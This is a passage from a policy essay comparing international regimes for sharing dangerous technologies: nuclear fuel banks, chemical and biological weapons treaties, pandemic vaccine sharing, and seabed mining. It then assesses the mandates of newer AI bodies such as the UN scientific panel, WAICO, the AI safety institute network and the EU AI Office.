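The reserve is also small. According to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*, it holds enough for about one full core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor. Operators usually replace about a third of a core at a time, so the bank could refuel one such reactor three times. The published criteria don't include a rule for choosing between two countries that need the fuel at the same time. A country that has lost its supply because it cannot pay is not eligible for fuel from the bank.

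So far this has not mattered. In The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the plant's operator says that no country had requested uranium from the bank since it opened. An unused reserve can still be a success if it discourages suppliers from cutting customers off. It is hard to tell whether the bank has done this, because the market for enriched uranium has several large sellers and few governments have lost access to all of them at once.

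### Why several countries distrusted the bank

The board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent. It may seem odd that developing countries hesitated over an offer of guaranteed fuel that they did not have to accept.

They were suspicious mainly because of an earlier proposal, which President Bush made in February 2004. He called for reliable fuel supplies for countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, and asked exporters to refuse the technology to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. The United States and a few other countries would have kept their plants, and everyone else would have had to buy fuel from them permanently. The NPT had already divided countries by whether they had tested a bomb before 1967. Bush's proposal would have added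 a second division, which no treaty provided for, by whether they had an enrichment plant in 2004.

Some of the abstainers had commercial interests at stake as well as principles. Brazil and Argentina had enrichment programmes, and South Africa had large uranium deposits and had once enriched uranium itself. All three could hope to export fuel one day instead of raw material, so a guaranteed supply of foreign fuel offered them little.

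The IAEA says that the bank does not affect its members' right to develop their own fuel-cycle facilities, and the conditions for a withdrawal do not require a country to give up enrichment. The fear was therefore legally mistaken, but it had some political basis. The Express Tribune reported that advocates of the bank also saw it as a way to dissuade countries from building enrichment plants. Once a guarantee exists, an exporter can ask a country with two reactors why it needs its own plant. The question is fair, because such a small plant makes expensive fuel and worries neighbouring countries.

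Iran's experience shows why a government might still want its own enrichment plant. In the 1970s, under the Shah, Iran lent $1bn towards the Eurodif enrichment plant in France and acquired an indirect share of about 10%. The revolutionary government first cancelled its nuclear contracts and then asked for the uranium, but France refused and Iran never received any. Iran later built centrifuges in secret, in breach of its safeguards agreement, so its own conduct did at least as much as Eurodif to create the dispute over its nuclear programme. But any government could still conclude from Eurodif that a share in a foreign plant may be worthless.

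The distrust has lasted. In its 2026 statement, the Non-Aligned Movement urged caution about fuel guarantees and said that any decision on multilateral approaches to the fuel cycle should require consensus. A consensus rule would prevent a majority from taking away a small country's rights, but it would also let one country block a larger and more useful fuel bank.

### The 2026 review conference

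The NPT's parties normally meet every five years to review the treaty. Their conference of April and May 2026, like those of 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

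The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the last draft had a section on peaceful use. The conference works by consensus, and without it did not adopt any of the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran also blocked a narrower decision on how to improve the reviews. The treaty's obligations continue unchanged, but the next review conference will not be held until 2031. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the parties still divided in November over both peaceful uses and weapons.

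An agreed document would probably not have settled which countries may enrich uranium. Goodman predicted before the conference that the only language on rights that could win consensus would quote the treaty without elaboration, and he calls debates about these rights "both bitter and pointless". A successful meeting in 2026 might, however, have prompted new funding. The 2010 conference was the occasion for a new IAEA fund for peaceful projects, to which the United States, Japan and others contributed.

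The attacks on Iran showed that a country can bomb another's nuclear plant even when the plant is under inspection, a problem Article IV does not address. The Non-Aligned Movement wants a binding treaty against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. But the United States and Iran dispute whether Iran's facilities were peaceful, and the IAEA had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. A ban would therefore need someone to decide, before any attack, which facilities it protected.

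### How the nuclear bodies fare on the four tests

The test results for the nuclear institutions vary with the kind of access. The table applies the tests to the IAEA, the only one of these institutions with a mandate to supply anything.

| Kind of access | Covers the dangerous form? | One rule for all countries? | Can supply without case-by-case consent? | Money and staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
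| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | On paper | No, exporters decide | No | No |
| Reactor fuel from the bank | Partly, the product only | Nearly | Yes, from its own stock | For about one reactor core |
| Medical and farming uses | Mostly not | Partly | Partly | $156m in 2024 |
| Nuclear weapons | No | No | No | No |

For peaceful use, the bank comes closest to passing. It applies published criteria to a product close to the dangerous technology, and the holder states have already given up control over the stock. It only nearly passes the second test because a country without a comprehensive safeguards agreement cannot qualify. That excludes India, Pakistan and Israel, as well as the five nuclear-weapon states, most of which do not need the bank. The small size of the stock is a more serious failing. The entire supply would refuel one large reactor three times, which can help a country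 through an emergency but cannot equalise access to nuclear power.

The IAEA fails more clearly on enrichment. Its Statute would allow it to provide a plant if a member supplied one, but no member has, and the agency can't make one do so. In practice, a country that wants centrifuges has to develop its own or satisfy an exporter, which is free to refuse. The fourth step of the argument therefore holds for the most dangerous civilian technology, with a small qualification for fuel.

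No body provides access to nuclear weapons because the treaty's parties decided that none should. The treaty lets five states keep their weapons on the understanding that they will negotiate disarmament. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* argues that this understanding is weakening, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Equal access to bombs would be a catastrophe, so the only equality worth wanting is that nobody has them. Neither the IAEA nor any other body can compel the five states to disarm.

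## Promises of access in biology, chemistry and the law of the sea

Two later treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC), closely copy the NPT's promise of the "fullest possible exchange". Unlike the NPT, both ban the weapons for every party. But neither settles who gets the materials and equipment that could be used in either a vaccine factory or a weapons programme.

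### Biology without an agency

The parties to the BWC promise in Article X to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biological agents and toxins. Those "in a position to do so" also promise to cooperate on preventing disease. As under the NPT, no government has to supply any particular item. The BWC has a small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva but no counterpart to the IAEA.

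The unit's main tool for Article X is a database that the parties set up in 2011. *International Cooperation and Assistance*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, describes how governments can file requests and offers, which the unit helps to match. A health ministry that needs a safety cabinet for its anthrax laboratory can ask for one, but nobody has to answer. The unit also runs a sponsorship programme that pays for delegates from developing countries to attend treaty meetings in Geneva. This gives their governments more of a say in the rules but does not provide laboratory equipment.

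In the 1990s the parties tried to strengthen the treaty by negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections and an organisation to run them. Pearson notes in *Article X* that the negotiating group's mandate explicitly included measures to put the promise of peaceful exchange into effect. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. This also ended the plans for an organisation that could have promoted exchange.

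Scientists share far more material and knowledge than the database suggests, through universities, companies, foreign aid and the WHO. But a government that exporters distrust can't use Article X to make them sell to it.

### Chemistry and the exporters' list

The CWC does have an agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The treaty also contains a more detailed promise of exchange, partly because its supporters needed developing countries to join. Zanders, a researcher on chemical weapons, explains that the chemical industry and the ability to make the weapons had spread around the world. Inspectors therefore needed access to factories in countries that had never had a chemical arsenal. Article XI protected those countries' trade and development, which gave them a reason to accept inspections.

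Under *Article XI*, parties have the right to make, buy, sell and use chemicals for permitted purposes. They also agree not to maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention and impede peaceful trade or research. The OPCW supports this with training, laboratory help and placements for chemists at companies abroad, but it doesn't hold a stock of chemicals or equipment for countries to draw on. The OPCW's *States Parties Bring Forward Ideas to Promote Peaceful Uses of Chemistry* (2016) describes a workshop on a framework for fully implementing Article XI, held 19 years after the treaty took effect.

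Exporting governments decide most of what a buyer can get. Many of them coordinate through the Australia Group, which formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had made mustard gas partly from ingredients bought from Western companies. One was thiodiglycol, which is also used in ballpoint ink. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group is an informal group with no treaty. The presentation *Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group* (2020) counts 43 members.

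The Australia Group publishes common lists of items that need an export licence. They include fermenters of 20 litres or more, which can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Under its *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), governments should consider the buyer's record, the stated use, the security of the site and the export controls of the buyer's country. Governments should refuse a sale if they judge that the buyer intends to make weapons or that there is a significant risk of diversion. The decision remains each government's "sole and sovereign judgment".

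Suppose a vaccine institute tries to buy a fermenter from a German company, the German government refuses, and the institute turns to a French company. Under the group's "no undercut" policy, the French government must consult the German government before it licenses an essentially identical sale. France can still approve the sale, but the institute has no right to join the consultation. The policy stops French companies from profiting from German caution, but it also means that one mistaken refusal may lead other countries to refuse the institute.

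#### Discrimination or prevention

Iran, Cuba and other developing countries have long complained that the group discriminates between parties to the same treaty. A country that has declared its chemical plants and admitted inspectors has done what the CWC requires, but exporters can refuse to sell to it because of intelligence it never sees. The guidelines also allow faster licensing for destinations that the exporter judges to have "consistently excellent non proliferation credentials". According to the WTO, the criteria for joining the group include making, exporting or transshipping controlled items, and existing members admit new ones by consensus. A country that only imports fermenters therefore can't join and help write the rules for selling them.

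Exporters reply that Article XI rules out only restrictions "incompatible" with the CWC's obligations. The CWC also prohibits helping anyone to make chemical weapons, so a refusal that prevents such help is compatible with the treaty. OPCW officials call the combination of this prohibition and the duty to allow trade "a very delicate balancing-act". Membership of the treaty is also weak evidence that a country has no chemical weapons programme. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. An exporter that treated every party alike could have supplied Syria's programme.

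The Australia Group also says that its licensing has a minimal effect on total trade and stops sales to only a small number of countries. This may be true, but total trade doesn't measure the effect on a country that can't buy what it needs. Refusing the sale of one fermenter could keep a national vaccine plant from opening without noticeably changing world trade figures.

The reply justifies some refusals, but not the lack of any check on them. A buyer's government can raise a dispute at the OPCW, whose Executive Council may try to mediate, but the council can't order an exporter to sell. An official who blocks the sale of a fermenter to protect a domestic vaccine maker can give the buyer the same answer as one who has solid evidence for refusing.

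### Help for a country under chemical attack

The CWC makes a firmer promise about protection. Under Article X of this convention, which is unrelated to Article X of the BWC, a party has the right to request and receive help if it considers that another state has used chemical weapons against it or is threatening to. "Assistance" here means detectors, protective clothing, decontamination equipment, antidotes and advice. OPCW's *Article X* sets out the procedure:

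1. The government sends its request, with supporting information, to the OPCW's Director-General.
2. He immediately passes it to all the parties, including those that have volunteered to dispatch emergency help within 12 hours.
3. He opens an investigation within 24 hours and completes it within 72, although he can extend it by up to 72 hours at a time.
4. The Executive Council meets within 24 hours of receiving his report and decides within another 24 whether to provide further help.
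5. If the council agrees, the Director-General provides the help immediately.

The council's 41 members decide by simple majority, so no single government can veto the request. If there is sufficient proof that there are victims and the need is urgent, the Director-General can use the resources he already has without waiting for a vote. A government under attack could get some help even if the attacker has allies on the council.

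Without an extension, the full procedure can take six days. Nerve agents can kill within minutes, so help that arrives after an attack mainly protects people against the next one. Training and equipment supplied in advance, which Article X also allows, help more. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the OPCW has trained Ukrainian responders and supplied detection equipment at Ukraine's request.

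The promise is weak on supply. Every party must do at least one of three things: pay into a voluntary fund, agree in advance to provide items on demand, or declare what it might offer. A modest declaration is enough. The victim therefore has a right to assistance but not to a specific quantity, such as 10,000 gas masks, and what it receives depends on what other countries chose to offer.

### Indonesia and the influenza samples

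Since 1952, laboratories around the world had sent influenza viruses to a WHO network free of charge. The network's experts used the viruses to track the disease, and companies used them to make vaccines. The arrangement was based on the assumption that everyone benefited, although most of the vaccine went to countries that could pay for it.

Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending samples of the virus at the end of 2006 and defended its refusal through 2007. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. She relied on the principle in the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity that states have sovereign rights over their genetic resources.

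The tactic alarmed many public health experts because a delay in spotting a dangerous mutation could have killed people everywhere, including in Indonesia. It was also hard to defend if it meant withholding warnings from countries as poor as Indonesia. But it worked to a considerable extent. Indonesia had something the vaccine-producing countries needed, unlike most countries that ask for a frontier model or an enrichment plant.

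After four years of negotiation, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Laboratories in the network receive virus samples under one standard agreement. A vaccine company that wants samples has to sign a separate agreement with the WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserve at least 10% at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The WHO can negotiate these percentages between 5% and 20%. Companies that use the network also pay a total of $28m a year, most of which helps countries prepare.

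The companies sign before anyone knows which country will need the vaccine, so they cannot choose recipients by friendship or price once a pandemic begins. But the framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic. Its definition of shared materials was also written for physical samples, and a company may now be able to make a vaccine from a published genetic sequence instead.

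Governments can also delay vaccine deliveries. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the Australian government wanted the manufacturer CSL to meet Australia's needs before exporting vaccine that the United States had ordered. If a close and wealthy ally had to wait, a poor country relying on a contract through the WHO might fare no better. No influenza pandemic has tested the framework since its adoption.

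### COVAX and the buyers who came first

COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus, so the influenza contracts did not apply. In 2020 the WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations set up COVAX, a programme to buy vaccines for many countries at once. UNICEF handled much of the delivery. COVAX aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and to cover up to 20% of the population in each participating country.

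COVAX's first shipment reached Ghana in February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain had begun vaccinating. By the end of that year it had delivered about 900 million doses, less than half its target. When it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories. It supplied about three-quarters of all the COVID-19 vaccine that low-income countries received, so its main failure was delivering late. Many people who died in 2021 could have lived if the doses that arrived in 2022 had reached them in time.

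Rich buyers got COVID-19 vaccines first because they ordered first and had money ready. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed contracts in mid-2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. By the end of that year, COVAX had raised about $2.4bn for poorer countries. In early 2021, countries with about a sixth of the world's people had reserved more than half of the doses on order. Manufacturers had little reason to break those contracts for COVAX, which had ordered later and paid less.

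The early orders benefited everyone because they paid for factories and trials when the vaccines might still have failed. Without them, there would probably have been fewer doses to share. This is a better argument for a country's first orders than for ordering a fifth dose per person. Britain also received about 540,000 doses through COVAX, which let wealthy countries join as paying members and keep their private contracts.

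COVAX then lost much of its early supply. It had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and the Indian government restricted exports in March 2021 as infections surged at home. Deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. India was protecting people in desperate need, but COVAX had no way to hold the government to the deliveries, because it had only a contract with the company and no treaty with India.

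Donated vaccines filled part of the gap, but they often arrived unannounced with a few weeks of shelf life, so health ministries couldn't plan rural campaigns around them. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because the doses were about to expire.

COVAX's initial sharing rule was also a compromise. Every participating country would receive doses at a similar rate until it had covered 20% of its people, and COVAX would then allocate further doses according to need. The rule was easy to explain and helped to attract members. But it meant that a country with few infections would get as large a share as one whose hospitals were full, though in practice the shortage of doses did more damage than the rule.

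### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, is an attempt to arrange the sharing in advance. Its Article 12 sets up a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) System. Countries would rapidly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and in return they would get a fair share of the resulting vaccines, medicines and tests.

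Under the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), during a pandemic emergency each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production as it is made. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to public health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

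Suppose that the world makes a billion doses a month and that companies with WHO contracts make 700 million of them. If they supplied the full 20%, the WHO would receive 140 million doses a month, at least 70 million of them free. This 14% of world output would go to countries that may contain half the world's people. Those countries could buy or make more, but the system by itself would only narrow the gap.

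The agreement is much weaker on sharing the ability to make vaccines. Under Article 11, as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, governments promote the transfer of technology "as mutually agreed", so a company can decline to share its methods. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), a Geneva Graduate Institute publication, reports that technology transfer was the last point of contention, with some countries wanting a strictly voluntary approach and others wanting stronger obligations. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that supports developing countries, criticises the agreement for relying heavily on voluntary commitments outside the sharing system.

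The WHO Pandemic Agreement is not in force. Negotiators left the details of its pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system to an annex, and countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts that annex. The negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026 and asked for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

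The hardest dispute is over genetic sequences. According to the Hindustan Times article *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to be able to access them anonymously. This is quick and suits researchers, but a company could download a sequence, develop a vaccine and owe nothing, because nobody would know it had used the system.

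African countries have proposed a "federated model" that would prevent this. Samples and data would stay with the country or region that supplied them, and a manufacturer would need both an access agreement with that country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). This would make users traceable, but a company racing to make a vaccine might have to wait for several agreements.

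Critics of strict conditions also argue that manufacturers may get the sequences elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate answered in November that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share more quickly when they can see what they get in return. Traceability gives countries a reason to share, but it can't bind a company that finds the same sequence in an open database. Attaching the obligation to the sale of a vaccine instead of the download of a sequence would avoid this problem, but the governments where the companies operate would have to enforce it.

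*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that after the September session countries were also still discussing which pathogens to cover and whether to exclude influenza, which already has its own framework. The ninth meeting ended on 13 November without a finished annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports progress on legally binding benefit-sharing and three more sessions planned for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

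Even a finished annex would not prevent export restrictions like India's, which held up vaccines meant for COVAX. Under the agreement, emergency trade restrictions should be targeted, proportionate and temporary, but they are not banned, and the WHO has no authority to order a government to lift them. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026. An American company could still sign a contract with the WHO, but the US government would not have promised to respect it.

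### The seabed and compulsory transfer

The negotiators of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea went further than the health negotiators have. They declared the minerals of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority would license mining there, share the financial gains and run its own mining company, the Enterprise.

Seabed mining is not a dangerous technology in the way that enrichment is, although it has military uses. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine using a ship it had passed off as a mining vessel. The Authority matters here mainly because governments gave it the power to obtain technology and then took that power away.

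Under the 1982 rules, a company applying to mine had to propose an area large enough for two operations of equal estimated value. The Authority would reserve one half for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company also had to promise to supply its own technology to the Enterprise, on fair and reasonable commercial terms, if the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. Developing countries planning to mine a reserved area could benefit from a similar promise.

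President Reagan declined to sign the convention, and compulsory transfer was one of his main objections. Britain and West Germany also declined to sign. The companies had a reasonable case against compulsory transfer, since few would spend heavily on a new machine if they had to sell its design to a competitor. Developing countries could answer that a reserved mining site is worth little to a country with no means of reaching it.

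A second agreement in 1994 set aside the compulsory rules. The Enterprise and developing countries now have to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they can't get it, the Authority may ask companies and their governments to cooperate. The change persuaded Germany and Britain to join, but the United States still has not ratified the convention.

The International Seabed Authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts, and contractors have trained hundreds of people from developing countries. Nobody has yet mined commercially under its rules, so it has no mining profits to share, and its own mining body, the Enterprise, has never operated a mine. Some areas reserved for the Enterprise or developing countries have gone to companies sponsored by small Pacific states but owned by a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. In April 2025 that firm's American subsidiary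 applied under US law to mine without the Authority's permission.

### Which regime came closest

The table applies the four tests of a mandate to each arrangement. The entries for the Pandemic Agreement assume that countries adopt the annex and bring the agreement into force.

| Arrangement | Covers the dangerous form? | One rule for all countries? | Can supply without case-by-case consent? | Money and staff? |
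|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC, peaceful exchange | On paper | No, exporters decide | No | A small unit |
| CWC, peaceful exchange | On paper | No, exporters decide | No | Enough for training |
| CWC, help against attack | No, protection only | Yes, for parties | Partly, from resources already given | Depends on contributions |
| Influenza framework | Yes, virus samples | Partly | Yes, up to the agreed shares | $28m a year |
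| COVAX | No, vaccines only | Nearly | No | Yes, but too late |
| Pandemic Agreement | Yes, samples and sequences | Partly | Up to the agreed shares | Not settled |
| Seabed Authority, 1982 rules | Mostly not | Yes, favouring poorer countries | On paper | Never tested |
| Seabed Authority since 1994 | Mostly not | Yes, favouring poorer countries | No | Enough to license and train |

The influenza framework comes closest. Laboratories in the network exchange the dangerous virus itself under standard terms, and manufacturers have agreed in advance to supply a share of their vaccine. It only partly passes the second test, because the WHO would allocate doses by risk and need, and no country has a right to a fixed amount. The CWC gives each country a clearer right to help against chemical attack, but that help depends on what other governments have offered.

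Companies accepted the influenza contracts because they wanted virus samples that other countries held. The seabed negotiators had less leverage, because a mining company that disliked the terms could wait and its government could stay out of the treaty.

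## What existing international AI bodies are mandated to do

Kenya belongs to more international AI bodies than most countries. As a UN member, it can take part in UN discussions of AI. In 2024 it helped found an international network of AI safety institutes, and in July 2026 it signed the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). When the June order cut off Kenyan users, neither the UN nor the network had a mandate to hear a complaint. Whether WAICO would help next time depends on what its members have agreed to do.

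### Advice and discussion at the UN

In August 2025 the General Assembly set the rules for two new bodies in its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, without telling governments what to do. They deal only with non-military AI.

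The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) commits to assessing the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. A health ministry that cannot test models itself could learn much from such a report. But the panel cannot require a developer to show it a model, let alone to give the ministry one. The United States does not support the panel's work. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

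The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers, first held in July 2026. Participants can discuss unequal access, but the meeting ends with a non-binding summary by its two chairs. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, observes that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding regulation and that nobody is discussing a treaty there. He calls the UN's discussions "meaningless", which is too harsh, since governments often talk for years before they negotiate; the influenza framework, for example, took four years.

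Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The Dialogue offers every UN member a seat, but it can't make rules, so a seat there doesn't give countries an equal say in them.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. No country had formally announced its membership before then (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but not the United States, Britain or any EU member (360.ru, *Russia and China Create an Organisation for Cooperation on AI*). Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and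 five other countries signed at the end of July (CCTV News, 2026, *More Countries Sign the Agreement*). By November there were 38 signatories.

WAICO therefore includes one of the two states that hold frontier models. It has no authority over the other, whose companies make the models that foreigners lost access to in June.

#### What members agreed to

Two of the organisation's four purposes seem close to a mandate for equal access. According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis of the agreement, these are to make AI technologies and services more accessible, and to create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI. The other two are to develop AI that serves people and is available to all, and for members to deal with AI's risks together.

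Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists what it will do:

1. Run a platform that matches supply and demand among members.
2. Help countries build their AI skills and capacity.
3. Coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards.
4. Support scientific cooperation and open-source AI.
5. Promote global governance of AI, in line with the UN's work.
6. Cooperate with other international organisations.

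WAICO's platform comes closest to providing access. If Kenya's health ministry wanted an AI model to check its hospitals' networks for flaws, it could post a request, and a Chinese company might offer a model and the engineers to run it. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar database of requests and offers, which has done little for access. WAICO's platform could do better, because China has capable models and wants foreign customers. But no company or government has to answer the request, and a supplier could choose Pakistan over Kenya without giving a reason.

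Members' firmest obligation is to pay annual contributions. Under the agreement, the organisation's Council decides the size of the budget and sets the contributions using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. It can adjust them for a country's wealth. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes. The Council can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, provided this does not distort the organisation's purposes. The organisation may earn revenue from joint projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services.

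The voting rules do not give China a veto. If the Council cannot reach consensus, it decides by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend, which would mean at least 26 if all 38 signatories joined. With 26 present, 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision even if the other eight voted against it. A group of poorer members could in theory outvote China and set up a programme to share frontier models.

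Member countries would still need the models. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might issue legally binding principles without a new treaty. I doubt it could, at least on access. Its tasks of matching, coordinating and promoting suit an organisation that helps willing governments. Under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the WHO case, a power to order a member to hand over technology would probably need a much clearer basis. China could pay its dues, vote for every resolution on accessibility and still refuse an export licence for its best model.

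#### Dangerous models

Members promise to address risks collectively, but none of the six functions mentions frontier models, vetting users or inspecting laboratories. The civilian limit also doesn't help much with a model that finds vulnerabilities, because a hospital and an army can use it to find the same flaw.

Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that the Shanghai conference held after the signing issued a statement supporting safeguards for frontier models, defined limits for AI agents and new trade rules for AI supply chains. The statement is separate from the agreement, so WAICO's members did not take on these commitments by joining. They might later write common rules on dangerous models through the organisation's work on standards, which could make exporters more willing to trust members, as safeguards did for nuclear trade.

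#### What Xi promised

China's president, Xi Jinping, made more specific offers in his speech at the conference. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. China will also set up centres for applying AI with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and will enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

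These are promises by the Chinese government, and the agreement gives WAICO's members no right to them. The training amounts to 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight per country if spread evenly over about 130 developing countries. Eight trained people could matter a great deal to a ministry with three analysts, but they would still need a model to work with. The warning system could save lives in a cyclone. Offering it to 30 countries is also much easier than sharing a model that can break into networks, because the system is a finished service with little potential for misuse.

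China already provides far more access through open-weight models. According to the same report, people have downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times. At the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which it says trails Fable 5 overall. Anyone can use open-weight models without belonging to WAICO. The agreement encourages open-source work but does not oblige China to keep allowing these releases.

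Supporters of WAICO might say that access to the strongest model is the wrong measure. *Meet the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (Xiong, 2026) describes a talk by Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University, who wants countries to build infrastructure, skills and data together instead of just getting permission to use a finished product. Shen warns that closed platforms tie a country to a single supplier. This concern is reasonable after what happened in June, and for many countries a reliable older model may be more useful than occasional access to Mythos. But a country that wants to build its own capacity needs chips, and WAICO's members have not promised each other those either.

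Kazakhstan's government described the benefits more modestly. Its notice on the draft mentions a narrower technology gap and access to an international venue for exchanging good practice and building capacity, according to Mail.ru's *Kazakhstan Becomes a Founder of the World Organisation for Cooperation on AI*.

#### Whether the agreement is in force

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *Decision on Ratifying the Agreement* (2026). In Yicai's *China First to Ratify the Agreement* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify it and that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

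Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, though Vesti.ru's *Agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organisation Accepted* notes that the foreign ministry still had to notify China, which keeps the official record. The two together are one short of the required number. Klerk.ru's *Russia Becomes a Co-founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. It is therefore unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet.

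Magliveras worries about the low threshold, because an organisation with three members would have a quorum of two. He says a single vote could then carry a decision, but this would require the other member to abstain, since one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds. Still, two governments could write the financial rules and the Council's procedures before most signatories had joined.

### Testing models in several countries

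The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. Its members compare testing methods and sometimes test the same model together, for example to check whether its safeguards work as well in Swahili as in English.

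The network is based on a mission statement, so it has no treaty, no common budget and no power over developers. Each institute relies on its own government for funding, and on companies or its own country's law for access to models. Members that learn to run the same tests can check each other's claims about danger, which would help any future body that controls access. But membership did not entitle Britain's institute to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, even though the United States also belongs to the network.

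The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has real power over the developers of general-purpose models, which it supervises under the EU's AI Act. It starts by requesting documents. If these don't settle whether the developer complies with the law, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model. Article 92 of the act allows it to request access to the model, including the source code, through an API or other technical means, and to appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher.

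Article 92 gives officials the right to test models. A hospital in Lisbon can't use it to get a model for its own defence, and even the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate to join the Mythos programme. Kenya can't use the power, although Kenyans benefit if a European test leads a developer to fix a model it sells everywhere.

European governments have written an explicit access mandate for another dangerous technology, nuclear energy. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 created an agency to supply nuclear materials on "the principle of equal access to sources of supply". The agency has the first option on materials produced in member states and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, although in practice power companies mostly negotiate their own and the agency approves them. Euratom is a regional exception to the fourth step of the argument. It is a good example of what a mandate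 can look like, but weak evidence that 190 countries would agree to one, because its members already share a market, a court and a legislature.

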